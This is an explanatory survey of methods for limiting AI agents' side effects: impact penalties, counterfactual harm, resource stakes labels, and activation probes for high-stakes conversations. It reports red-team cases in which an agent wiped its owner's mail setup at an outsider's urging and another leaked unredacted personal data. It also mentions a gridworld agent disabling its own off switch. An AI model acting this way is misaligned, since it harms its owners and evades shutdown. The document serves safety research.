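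*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. It measures how well an agent performs rather than how much the agent changes its environment, but asking a person is a more natural default for a software agent than doing nothing.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for goals that the agent isn't pursuing. For each one, Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most future reward the agent could expect to earn on that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The method then adjusts the task reward:

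penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The scale is normally the sum of Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing), so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The number λ controls how cautious the agent is.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 in their main tests and found that as few as five were enough. Damaging a factory machine interferes with most goals that involve the factory, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designer should have specified.

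They tried several versions in five gridworlds. The program had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
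| Attainable utility, starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The full method uses the stepwise baseline and penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. But some gains are good. Making a backup is about the least destructive thing an agent can do, yet this formula could penalise it because it gives the agent more options.

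The full method also needs a model of the environment to simulate the future. Without one, the program disabled its off switch. It had two steps in which to do so, and its estimate for doing nothing at the first step assumed that it would disable the switch at the second, so disabling the switch immediately looked almost the same as doing nothing. In a simplified case where staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down.

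Using random goals doesn't distinguish deleting the log from deleting the customer table either. Suppose a random goal gives each of the four disk states a value between 0 and 1. The best of four such values averages 0.8 and the best of two averages about 0.67, so deleting either file lowers the average best value by about 0.13.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues started their 2020 paper from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Their agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do so:

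bonus(*s*) = β × D(*s*) × Σ F(*i*) × V*ᵢ*(*s*)

F(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, and V*ᵢ*(*s*) is the expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps task *i* would take from state *s*. D(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and all states were equally likely to be the goal.

This bonus on its own brought back the sushi problem, because taking the dish off the belt keeps every future task involving sushi possible. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by imagining a second agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The first agent earns the bonus only once both have finished, so γ^*N* becomes γ^max(*N*, *N*′), where *N*′ is the second agent's number of steps. If the task would have been impossible by default, *N*′ is infinite and the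 bonus is zero whatever the first agent does. They proved that in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result, this removes the incentive to interfere. The bonus then creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it also treats the two files alike when future tasks are equally likely.

The method avoided side effects in the box game and in a game about collecting two coins from among two boxes. A simpler reward for staying able to return to the starting state failed in both. Both games require an irreversible move, and after making it the program could not lose any more of that reward by causing side effects. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated it caused an average of 0.22 side effects per game with one box, 0.53 with two and 1.04 with three, compared with 1, 2 and 3 without any bonus. Even the three-box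 game takes place on a small grid, which is far simpler than a company's servers.

### Protecting the agent's options or other people's

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. If an agent changes the permissions on a shared folder so that only it can open the files, the staff lose their documents, but the agent can still do everything it could do before, so its penalty may be close to zero. Conversely, an agent that gives up an administrator's password when it finishes a job is following good security practice, but it loses access to a great many states.

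The paper's design first rules out actions that would unacceptably harm the person the agent is looking after, then lets the agent pursue its objective only among the remaining actions. The agent therefore needs a definition of harm to someone other than itself.

### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

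| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

The survival rates are identical, but doctors prefer treatment 1, because nobody dies of it. To express this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, written *ā*:

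harm(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, U(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*))

In this formula, *a* is the action the agent took, *x* is the situation, *y* is the outcome, and U is how good the result is for the person affected. The sum runs over each outcome *y*\* that the default might have produced, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum with zero keeps only the cases where the default would have been better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its advantage over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1).

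An agent can then subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ is its aversion to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can make the investment up to 20 times larger, shrink it, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes that trade, and may shrink or even cancel the investment, because it treats all possible losses alike, including those the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never lowers the expected return. It enlarges the investment if its aversion to harm is weak and makes the trade if the aversion is strong.

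Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a statistical model of doses of the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly lower than the one with the largest average improvement reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. Averages can hide harm whenever people respond differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point with a harm rate, the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. It applies this measure to sequential decisions.

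### The main theorem

Richens and colleagues proved that counterfactuals can't be reliably replaced by fixes such as subtracting extra points for deaths after treatment 2. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative is at least as good for the person on average and causes less expected harm. For any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof assumes that outcomes, and not just the choice of action, matter to the person.

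For example, suppose the disease changes so that treatment 1 kills people instead of treatment 2, while both survival rates stay at 80%. The survival data look the same, so an agent with extra penalties for treatment 2 keeps choosing treatment 1. By contrast, an objective that subtracts counterfactual harm is never strictly harmful.

The theorem shows that such changes exist but doesn't show that they are common. Subtracting counterfactual harm also works only if the agent's causal model, its description of what causes what, is correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining expected harm relative to an agent's internal model.

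### Choosing the default

The same action can be harmful or harmless depending on the default it is compared with. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would call that harm, so Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever uses the formula.

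Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm under this definition. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the medicine hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues would answer that the right comparison here is with no treatment. That gives the expected result, but the user has to know which answer is sensible before choosing the default. Similarly, if a company made running its nightly cleanup script the default, the formula would always give zero harm for running it.

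Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have. Their definition still depends on judging what people can expect. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are a normal part of his income, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

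### When something else would have done the damage

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 11 p.m. and a faulty script would have deleted it at midnight. The company lost only an hour of access compared with what would have happened if the agent had left the volume alone, so the simple formula gives almost no harm. Philosophers call such cases preemption. In Beckers and colleagues' example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack harmed him even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

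Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by following only some of the paths from cause to effect. To judge the agent's direct harm, they would hold the script's actual behaviour fixed. The script deleted nothing, because the volume was already gone. With that behaviour held fixed, the volume would have survived without the agent's command, so the agent is responsible for the whole loss.

But someone has to decide which paths to follow, and the choice can reverse the result. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly instead of under torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues conclude that the cases need two different measures, direct harm and total harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that this leaves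 too much room to tailor the answer, and that choosing paths needs a more principled method.

Overdetermination, in which several causes all operate and each is sufficient alone, is harder for the simple formula. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a man who dies of poison given to him by two people. The software equivalent would be two agents deleting the same volume at the same moment. If either command were removed, the other would still delete the volume, so the formula assigns each agent zero counterfactual harm even though the company has lost its data. Following selected paths doesn't help, because neither command affects the other. Beckers and colleagues' definition can treat the two commands together as the cause, but it provides no way to divide the blame.

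Their definition is also hard to check in practice, because doing so means searching through alternative actions and combinations of facts to hold fixed. They concede that this is intractable in general, but expect most real cases to need only small models. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition can't handle their drug example, where the dose can take any value in a range.

The total comparison is often the useful one for an agent deciding whether to act, because the agent is choosing between futures, not assigning blame. But an agent that used only this comparison could justify deleting anything it expected someone else to delete soon.

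### Little use with language-model agents so far

Very few researchers have applied these measures to language-model agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that existing impact measures suit simple environments such as gridworlds, and are difficult to apply to advanced agents because they can't observe the full state of the systems they work in. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) note a further problem with counterfactuals in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. A language model's action is often implicit in the text it writes, so there is no fixed list of alternatives to compare it with. They propose comparing high-level features of actions instead of individual words, and tried this on text games and text generation.

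*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to applying the attainable utility penalty directly. It replaced the values in the penalty with scores from smaller language models and cut the rate of ethical violations in a text game from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity, an agent's control over its future, but uses it to evaluate agents' capabilities rather than to restrain them.

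Kovalenko and Redchych observe that researchers have mostly dealt with side effects in language-model agents by testing for them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs across 201 office tasks and 11 models, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. It counted changes the user had not authorised. This is easier to check than an impact formula, but it treats trivial and disastrous changes alike. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended damage along the way.

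A rough version of the future-task idea could still be practical. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary goals related to the agent's work would be enough to make it cautious, even when it can't see everything. Before deleting vol-7, an agent could list jobs that people at the shop may want done next week, such as shipping orders, refunding a customer, closing the month's accounts and running the tests. It could then work out which would fail without the volume. If only staging uses vol-7, none should fail once the agent has loaded the new test data. If production uses it, the shipping, refund and accounting jobs would probably fail.

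This would replace an average over billions of states with a few questions that a language model can reason about, and it would count other people's options as well as the agent's. But it depends on a good list. An agent that left the accounts off the list would miss that loss, and it can't know about an audit that nobody has mentioned.

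## Record how much each resource matters

Impact formulas can't show an agent that a company would miss its customer table more than its debugging log. That depends on what people want, so somebody has to write it down where the agent can read it. A stakes label is a machine-readable note on a resource that records how much its loss would matter. Even a company without such labels usually keeps other records that an agent could use:

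| Record | Who maintains it | How it goes stale | How it misleads an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or environment tag | Whoever created the resource | Customers start using a "test" server | An engineer builds production from a staging template and copies its tags too |
| Deletion protection | An administrator | Somebody switches it off for a migration and forgets to switch it back on | It protects the database server but not the rows inside |
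| Data classification | Security or legal staff | A team adds customer data after the review | One rating covers valuable and worthless files alike |
| Dependency graph | Monitoring software or engineers | A new service starts using an old database | A monthly job leaves no trace in last week's traffic |
| Owner record | Managers and engineers | People change jobs | The owner may not be the person who would suffer |
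| Backup status | Backup software | The backup schedule stops but the last "success" remains on display | The software has been copying an empty folder every night |

### Names, tags and deletion protection

An agent usually sees a resource's name without looking anything up, so names are easy to use and easy to trust too much. A tag is a short note attached to a cloud resource, such as `environment=production`. Tags are more explicit than names, but only if people fill them in. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one organisation that did not use the standard owner and team tags at all. A tag with a single value also can't describe a resource that staging and production share, as the PocketOS volume may have been.

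Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off. Unlike a tag, it works even if the agent ignores it. It is also weak evidence that the resource matters, since somebody may have chosen to protect it. But if the company's template protects every volume, including scratch disks, the agent learns nothing from the setting. An unprotected volume may still matter if nobody got round to protecting it. If the agent's credential lets it change settings, the agent can turn the protection off with one tool call.

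### Data classification

Many organisations classify data by how much damage a security failure would do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scheme for federal agencies, known as FIPS 199. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) sets out three kinds of loss, and an agency rates each kind of information separately for all three:

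| Objective | What counts as a loss |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised disclosure |
| Integrity | Unauthorised modification or destruction |
| Availability | Disruption of access or use |

Each rating is low, moderate or high. A low rating means the organisation can still do its main work, but noticeably less well. A moderate rating means it becomes significantly less effective, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means it can't perform one or more of its main functions, or people may die.

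Separate ratings help an agent because they correspond to different actions. Emailing a table to a stranger is a loss of confidentiality, deleting it is a loss of integrity, and detaching the disk that stores it is a loss of availability. NIST's 2004 bulletin about the standard, *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, gives the example of public information that would have a low impact if disclosed but a moderate impact if its integrity or availability were lost. An agent could copy such information freely but would need to be careful about deleting it.

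A whole system takes the highest rating of anything on it, separately for each objective. If a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate, moderate and low, and office records rated low on all three, the system is rated moderate, moderate and low. This is sensible for choosing security controls, which have to suit the most sensitive data they protect. It is less useful to an agent cleaning up files, because a scratch folder gets the same rating as the customer database on the same server. The agent also needs the folder's own rating.

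Small system files can matter more than they appear to. NIST requires agencies to protect password files and cryptographic keys at the same level as the most critical user information. If an agent deletes the only key to an encrypted customer database, it has in effect deleted the database.

### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph records which services rely on which others, so a program can use it to estimate how far a failure would spread. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that checks repairs proposed by a language model. It scores each action *a* with

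B(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within a chosen number of steps of the target. The weight *w*(*s*) reflects the service's traffic, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the chance that action *a* affects it.

Suppose deleting vol-7 would certainly stop the shop's checkout, its refunds page and a nightly list of parcels for the warehouse. If these account for 60%, 5% and 0.1% of traffic, the score is 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.651. The warehouse list adds only 0.001, although nobody can pack a parcel without it. Traffic understates the importance of services that people use rarely but need badly, such as payroll.

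GuardedAct labels the score low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. The labels therefore depend on how severe those incidents were. In a company with a history of disasters, "low" could still be serious.

Some dependencies don't show up in traffic. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) lists as examples files that a program generates from other files, database tables that feed a scheduled job, and logging settings that belong to a product feature. The paper also points out that the impact of a change depends on both which resources it affects and who owns them.

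### Owners and the people who would lose something

Ahlgren and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, define an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for a resource. The right person to contact depends on the purpose, since the engineer who reviews changes to a program may not be the one on call when it fails. Ownership also changes over time, and sometimes the best person to ask has just left. Among about 100,000 scheduled data jobs at the company, owners changed roughly 10,000 times in four months, partly because staff were making a special effort to correct the records.

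If nobody has recorded a resource's owner, software may be able to infer one. Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security built a system that traces ownership through tags, work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories. A tag might lead to a software project, and the project to the employee who wrote its latest changes. If an automated program created the resource, the system looks for the person whose ticket or code triggered the program.

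A test compared the system with a general coding agent on 100 cloud resources from one organisation. The coding agent could read the live systems but had no background information about the organisation. A judging model checked the evidence for each person either of them found.

| Person's link to the resource | People confirmed | Found by the inference system | Found by the general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
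| Named on it, or recorded as its creator | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Builds, changes, runs or answers for it | 141 | 131 | 53 |
| Weaker links, including people who only rely on it | 40 | 20 | 29 |

The inference system did much better where the resource itself didn't name an owner. It cost about 63 cents per resource, which is little compared with the cost of losing a database, though that figure excludes the one-off work of learning the organisation's habits. The totals leave out any owners both systems missed, and another organisation might keep its tickets less carefully.

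The last row matters more for deletions than for the researchers' purpose, which was to find people who could fix a security problem. Their scoring therefore normally gives someone who relies on a resource a quarter of the weight of someone who builds it. But the people who rely on a resource may have the most to lose if it is deleted. A warehouse manager who has never opened the shop's database still needs the list it produces. The agent therefore needs to know both whom to ask and who would be hurt, and these are often different people.

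### Two cases from *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that dealt with several people at once. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and command-line access on isolated machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it.

In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She agreed, and agreed again when it asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its local mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

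Ash asked for confirmation before acting, but it asked someone who had nothing to lose from the reset. A safety check that only counted confirmations would have allowed this action.

In another case, the researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an owner's ordinary emails. The agent, Jarvis, refused when an outsider asked for the Social Security number directly, but supplied the full emails unredacted when the outsider asked for those instead. A confidentiality rating on the mailbox might have helped, because it applies to the contents however someone words the request.

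Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a stakeholder model, a representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with, whom their actions could affect, and what they owe each person. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases can't show how common such failures are. An owner record might not have saved the mail setup, because Ash's standing instructions already identified its owner. Ash also needed to recognize that the planned reset would leave that person without email.

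### Why one score is not enough

Reducing all these records to one number per resource would be convenient, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this to limit the damage that a chain of agents can do. When a company deploys a resource, its infrastructure assigns the resource a number from 0 to 1, and each agent has a budget. An agent with a budget of 0.5 that has used 0.4 can't access anything rated above 0.1. An agent can't give its helpers a larger budget than its own, so many small harms can't add up without limit.

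However, the number is the same whether the agent reads the resource or erases it. The number is also hard to choose at deployment, because a new shop's order database is empty on the day the shop launches. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own measure, which combines the sensitivity of resources with their positions in a company's hierarchy. Two actions on the same resource are at distance zero even if one lists the files and the other deletes them, so the design handles the type of operation separately.

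Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, distinguish six factors that affect how dangerous an action is. An agent would have to look in different places to find them:

| Factor | Less dangerous | More dangerous | Where an agent could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A scheduling error | Leaked credentials | The planned tool call |
| Scale | One recipient | All employees | The tool call's arguments |
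| Target susceptibility | Operational logs | Health records | Data classification |
| System dependency | A personal draft | A company-wide email template | Dependency graph |
| Oversight | A required confirmation | Immediate execution | Approval settings |
| Reversibility | A file that someone can undelete | A public disclosure | Backup status and the type of action |

Researchers changed one factor at a time in recorded tasks and asked 20 models for the next step. When they removed the review that would have come before an action, 52.3% of the previously safe cases became unsafe. A label recording the target's stakes would probably have been the same in both versions.

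Timing and actions elsewhere can also change the stakes while the resource stays the same. Losing access to a payroll database is worse on the morning of payday than the day after. A folder of photographs matters much more once somebody deletes its only backup.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) keeps three numbers for each proposed repair instead of one:

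**r** = [*b*, 1 − ρ, *u*]

Here *b* is how far the effect would spread through the dependency graph, ρ is how hard it is to reverse, and *u* is how uncertain the estimate is. A widespread but brief restart might score [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], and a permanent deletion that affects one team might score [0.1, 0.8, 0.1]. The averages are identical, but the agent should warn users before the restart and make a backup before the deletion.

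### Severity scales and the trouble with multiplying ranks

Safety engineers have used severity categories for decades. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, has four, which cover injury, money and damage to the environment. The first two look like this:

| Category | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
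| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

The standard uses a lookup table to combine severity with probability. In the table, a catastrophic hazard is at least a medium risk, however improbable, unless it has been eliminated.

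Other methods multiply ranks. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers traditionally rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". But these ranks are ordinal, meaning they show the order of items but not how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Multiplying ordinal ranks can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose severity 1 means a loss of $1,000 and likelihood 1 means a chance of 1 in 1,000, and each further step on either scale multiplies the figure by ten:

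| Mistake | Severity | Likelihood | Product of ranks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the order database | 5 ($10 million) | 1 (1 in 1,000) | 5 | $10,000 |
| Deleting a reporting database | 3 ($100,000) | 2 (1 in 100) | 6 | $1,000 |

Multiplying the ranks puts the reporting database first, although its expected loss is a tenth as large. Adding the ranks would give the right order here because every step is a factor of ten, but most scales are less regular. An agent is safer estimating losses in money, hours or people affected, or using a table in which somebody has considered each combination.

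Decimal scores can have the same problem. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) assigns 0.4 to internal operations, 0.7 to a customer data platform, 0.9 to a system of record and 1.0 to revenue flow. The order is plausible for many businesses. But a program that multiplied these scores by a probability would treat revenue flow as two and a half times as important as internal operations, and the labels alone can't justify that ratio.

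### Inferring value from what people have kept

When nobody has labeled a resource, the state of the environment may show what people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that enters a room with a vase in it. If someone has been walking around the room for a while and the vase is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it.

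Their method imagines that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for *T* steps before the robot arrived. It represents her preferences as a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. It then looks for the weights that make the present state *s*₀ most probable:

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(history | θ)

The sum covers every history that ends in *s*₀. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely routes would have broken one, so an intact vase would be surprising. The robot adds the inferred weights to the reward its designer specified, and a constant sets the balance between the two.

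The researchers compared this method with relative reachability, the penalty for making states unreachable, in several gridworlds:

| Test | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Pass | Pass |
| Collect apples, with no instruction to do so | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, with no instruction to do so | Fail | Pass |
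| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Pass | Fail |

In the battery test, relative reachability penalises using up a battery because doing so is irreversible. But a robot that infers preferences could tell from the missing battery and the running train that Alice had been willing to use batteries to power the train. An agent could similarly learn from a company's habits that the company routinely deletes old build files but never deletes invoices.

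In the last test, the inference failed because Alice's route to her goal went nowhere near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The method gave broken vases almost no weight, and the robot walked through the vase. When the researchers stopped specifying where Alice had started, the robot avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes then passed close to it.

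All of this took place in small worlds, where the researchers gave the program the complete rules and chose the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the known rules with learned models and reproduced a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That removes some of the limits, but a simulated body is still much simpler than a company.

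Cloud storage often resembles the vase that Alice never went near. A disk doesn't break because nobody looks after it, so forgotten test data and a treasured archive may both survive for years. Survival means more if somebody had a reason to delete the disk and didn't. Suppose there is an even chance that anyone wants a particular volume. In last spring's clean-up, staff kept 99% of the volumes that people wanted and 20% of those that nobody wanted. The probability that somebody wants a volume that survived is then

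(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.83

Without the clean-up, both kinds of volume would have survived and the probability would still be 0.5. Signs of upkeep, such as somebody enlarging the disk last month, are also useful. If the agent finds none, it has learned very little, and it would repeat the robot's mistake if it concluded that nobody cares.

### A sample record for vol-7

A good record keeps different kinds of loss apart and gives a source and date for each value. If vol-7 turned out to hold the shop's production database, its record might look like this:

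```
resource:      vol-7, main account, region 2
               [provider, today 16:02]
attached_to:   prod-db-1, production
               [provider, today 16:02]
owner:         orders team, on-call engineer
               [staff directory, 1 December]
relied_on_by:  checkout, refunds, warehouse, month-end accounts
               [settings, 30 November; finance team, 3 November]
impact:        disclosure moderate; destruction high; outage high
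               [security review, 9 September]
copies:        midnight copy in a separate account; restore takes 40 min
               [backup log, today 00:14; rehearsal, 12 November]
worst_times:   evenings; last two days of the month
               [orders team, 3 November]
protection:    provider refuses deletion
               [provider, today 16:02]
```

Software can fill in the attached server, the latest copy and the deletion protection, and can refresh them just before the agent acts. People have to supply the impact ratings, the worst times and the fact that the finance team relies on the database at the end of the month. Nobody is likely to write all this for thousands of volumes, so a company could set values for a whole account or application and write individual records only for the exceptions.

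Before acting, an agent needs to combine this record with a description of the action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a description for AI advice in industrial plants. It includes the proposed action, the evidence and its sources, any checks already made, the authority for the action, the level of confidence, and how to recover if the action goes wrong. With both the record and the description, a program can determine that the "destruction" rating applies to `delete_volume("vol-7")` and that the last midnight copy is 16 hours old.

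The resource record has no field for permission, which depends on what the user has allowed.

### Missing, contradictory and untrusted fields

An agent should read an empty field as "unknown", not "low". *AI Native Asset Intelligence* uses separate labels for resources with no relevant data and resources whose data are of unknown sensitivity. If a query can't find the missing value, the agent should assume the worst plausible value for any field relevant to its planned action. For a deletion, a missing disclosure rating matters little, but if the `copies` field is missing, the agent should assume that no copy would survive.

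If a company has labelled nothing, this rule would make every scratch disk look important. The company can prevent that by setting a low-stakes default where the stakes are known to be low, such as in an account that only testers can use. The default is set for the whole account, not for each disk, so the agent still has to check that nothing in production uses the disk.

When fields contradict each other, the agent should trust what it can observe over what somebody wrote earlier. If a tag describes vol-7 as staging but the provider lists a production server using it, the agent should treat the volume as production. The agent should also keep observations separate from inferences, as Gilat and colleagues do. They treat a person's assignment to a ticket that names a system as a fact, but treat the conclusion that the person works on that system as an inference.

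If no query can settle a contradiction, the agent should use the more serious value, not an average, and report the conflict so that somebody can correct the record. Misra and colleagues use hard checks that a good result elsewhere can't offset, and they count verifying, holding and escalating as proper actions when the evidence is poor. For vol-7, an excellent backup record doesn't make up for not knowing which server uses the disk.

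Records from untrusted parties need the same caution as tool annotations, since anyone who can create a volume may also be able to tag it "disposable". *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for running agents, does not assume that tool outputs, outside content or server descriptions are trustworthy. A workable rule is to let untrusted text raise the agent's estimate of the stakes but never lower it. Misra and colleagues similarly let authority narrow when evidence deteriorates, but not widen on the model's claim that it needs more.

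Someone who wanted to obstruct the agent could still mark every scratch disk as critical, and a person would then have to remove the false labels.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the records it relies on. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could change any file in their workspaces, including their operating instructions, so they could have rewritten any stakes label stored there.

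## Check whether the model itself recognises high stakes

A record that vol-7 holds the production database prevents a deletion only if the record changes what the model does next. Researchers have tested whether models recognise high stakes at all by looking for signs of this in their internal activations.

### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers per token. The numbers depend on the surrounding text, so "delete" gets different activations in a sentence about a draft than in one about patient records.

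A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for stakes, researchers run texts with known labels through the model and save the activations from one layer. They then look for a list of weights θ that gives high totals for high-stakes texts and low totals for the others. The simplest probe averages the activations over all the tokens, giving *ā*, and computes

P(high stakes) = σ(θ · *ā*)

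where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only two numbers per token and the weights were 2 and −1. A text with average activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. One with averages of 0.2 and 1.4 would get −1 and 0.27. The language model itself doesn't change.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, and later turned them into safety monitors. A working probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

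### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduces probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

The researchers generated the training data with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on a few telling words, so they had it generate situations first, then messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and discarded messages with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the stakes.

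They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and examples of tool use. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best probe gave extra weight to the tokens that mattered most, but weighting all tokens equally worked nearly as well.

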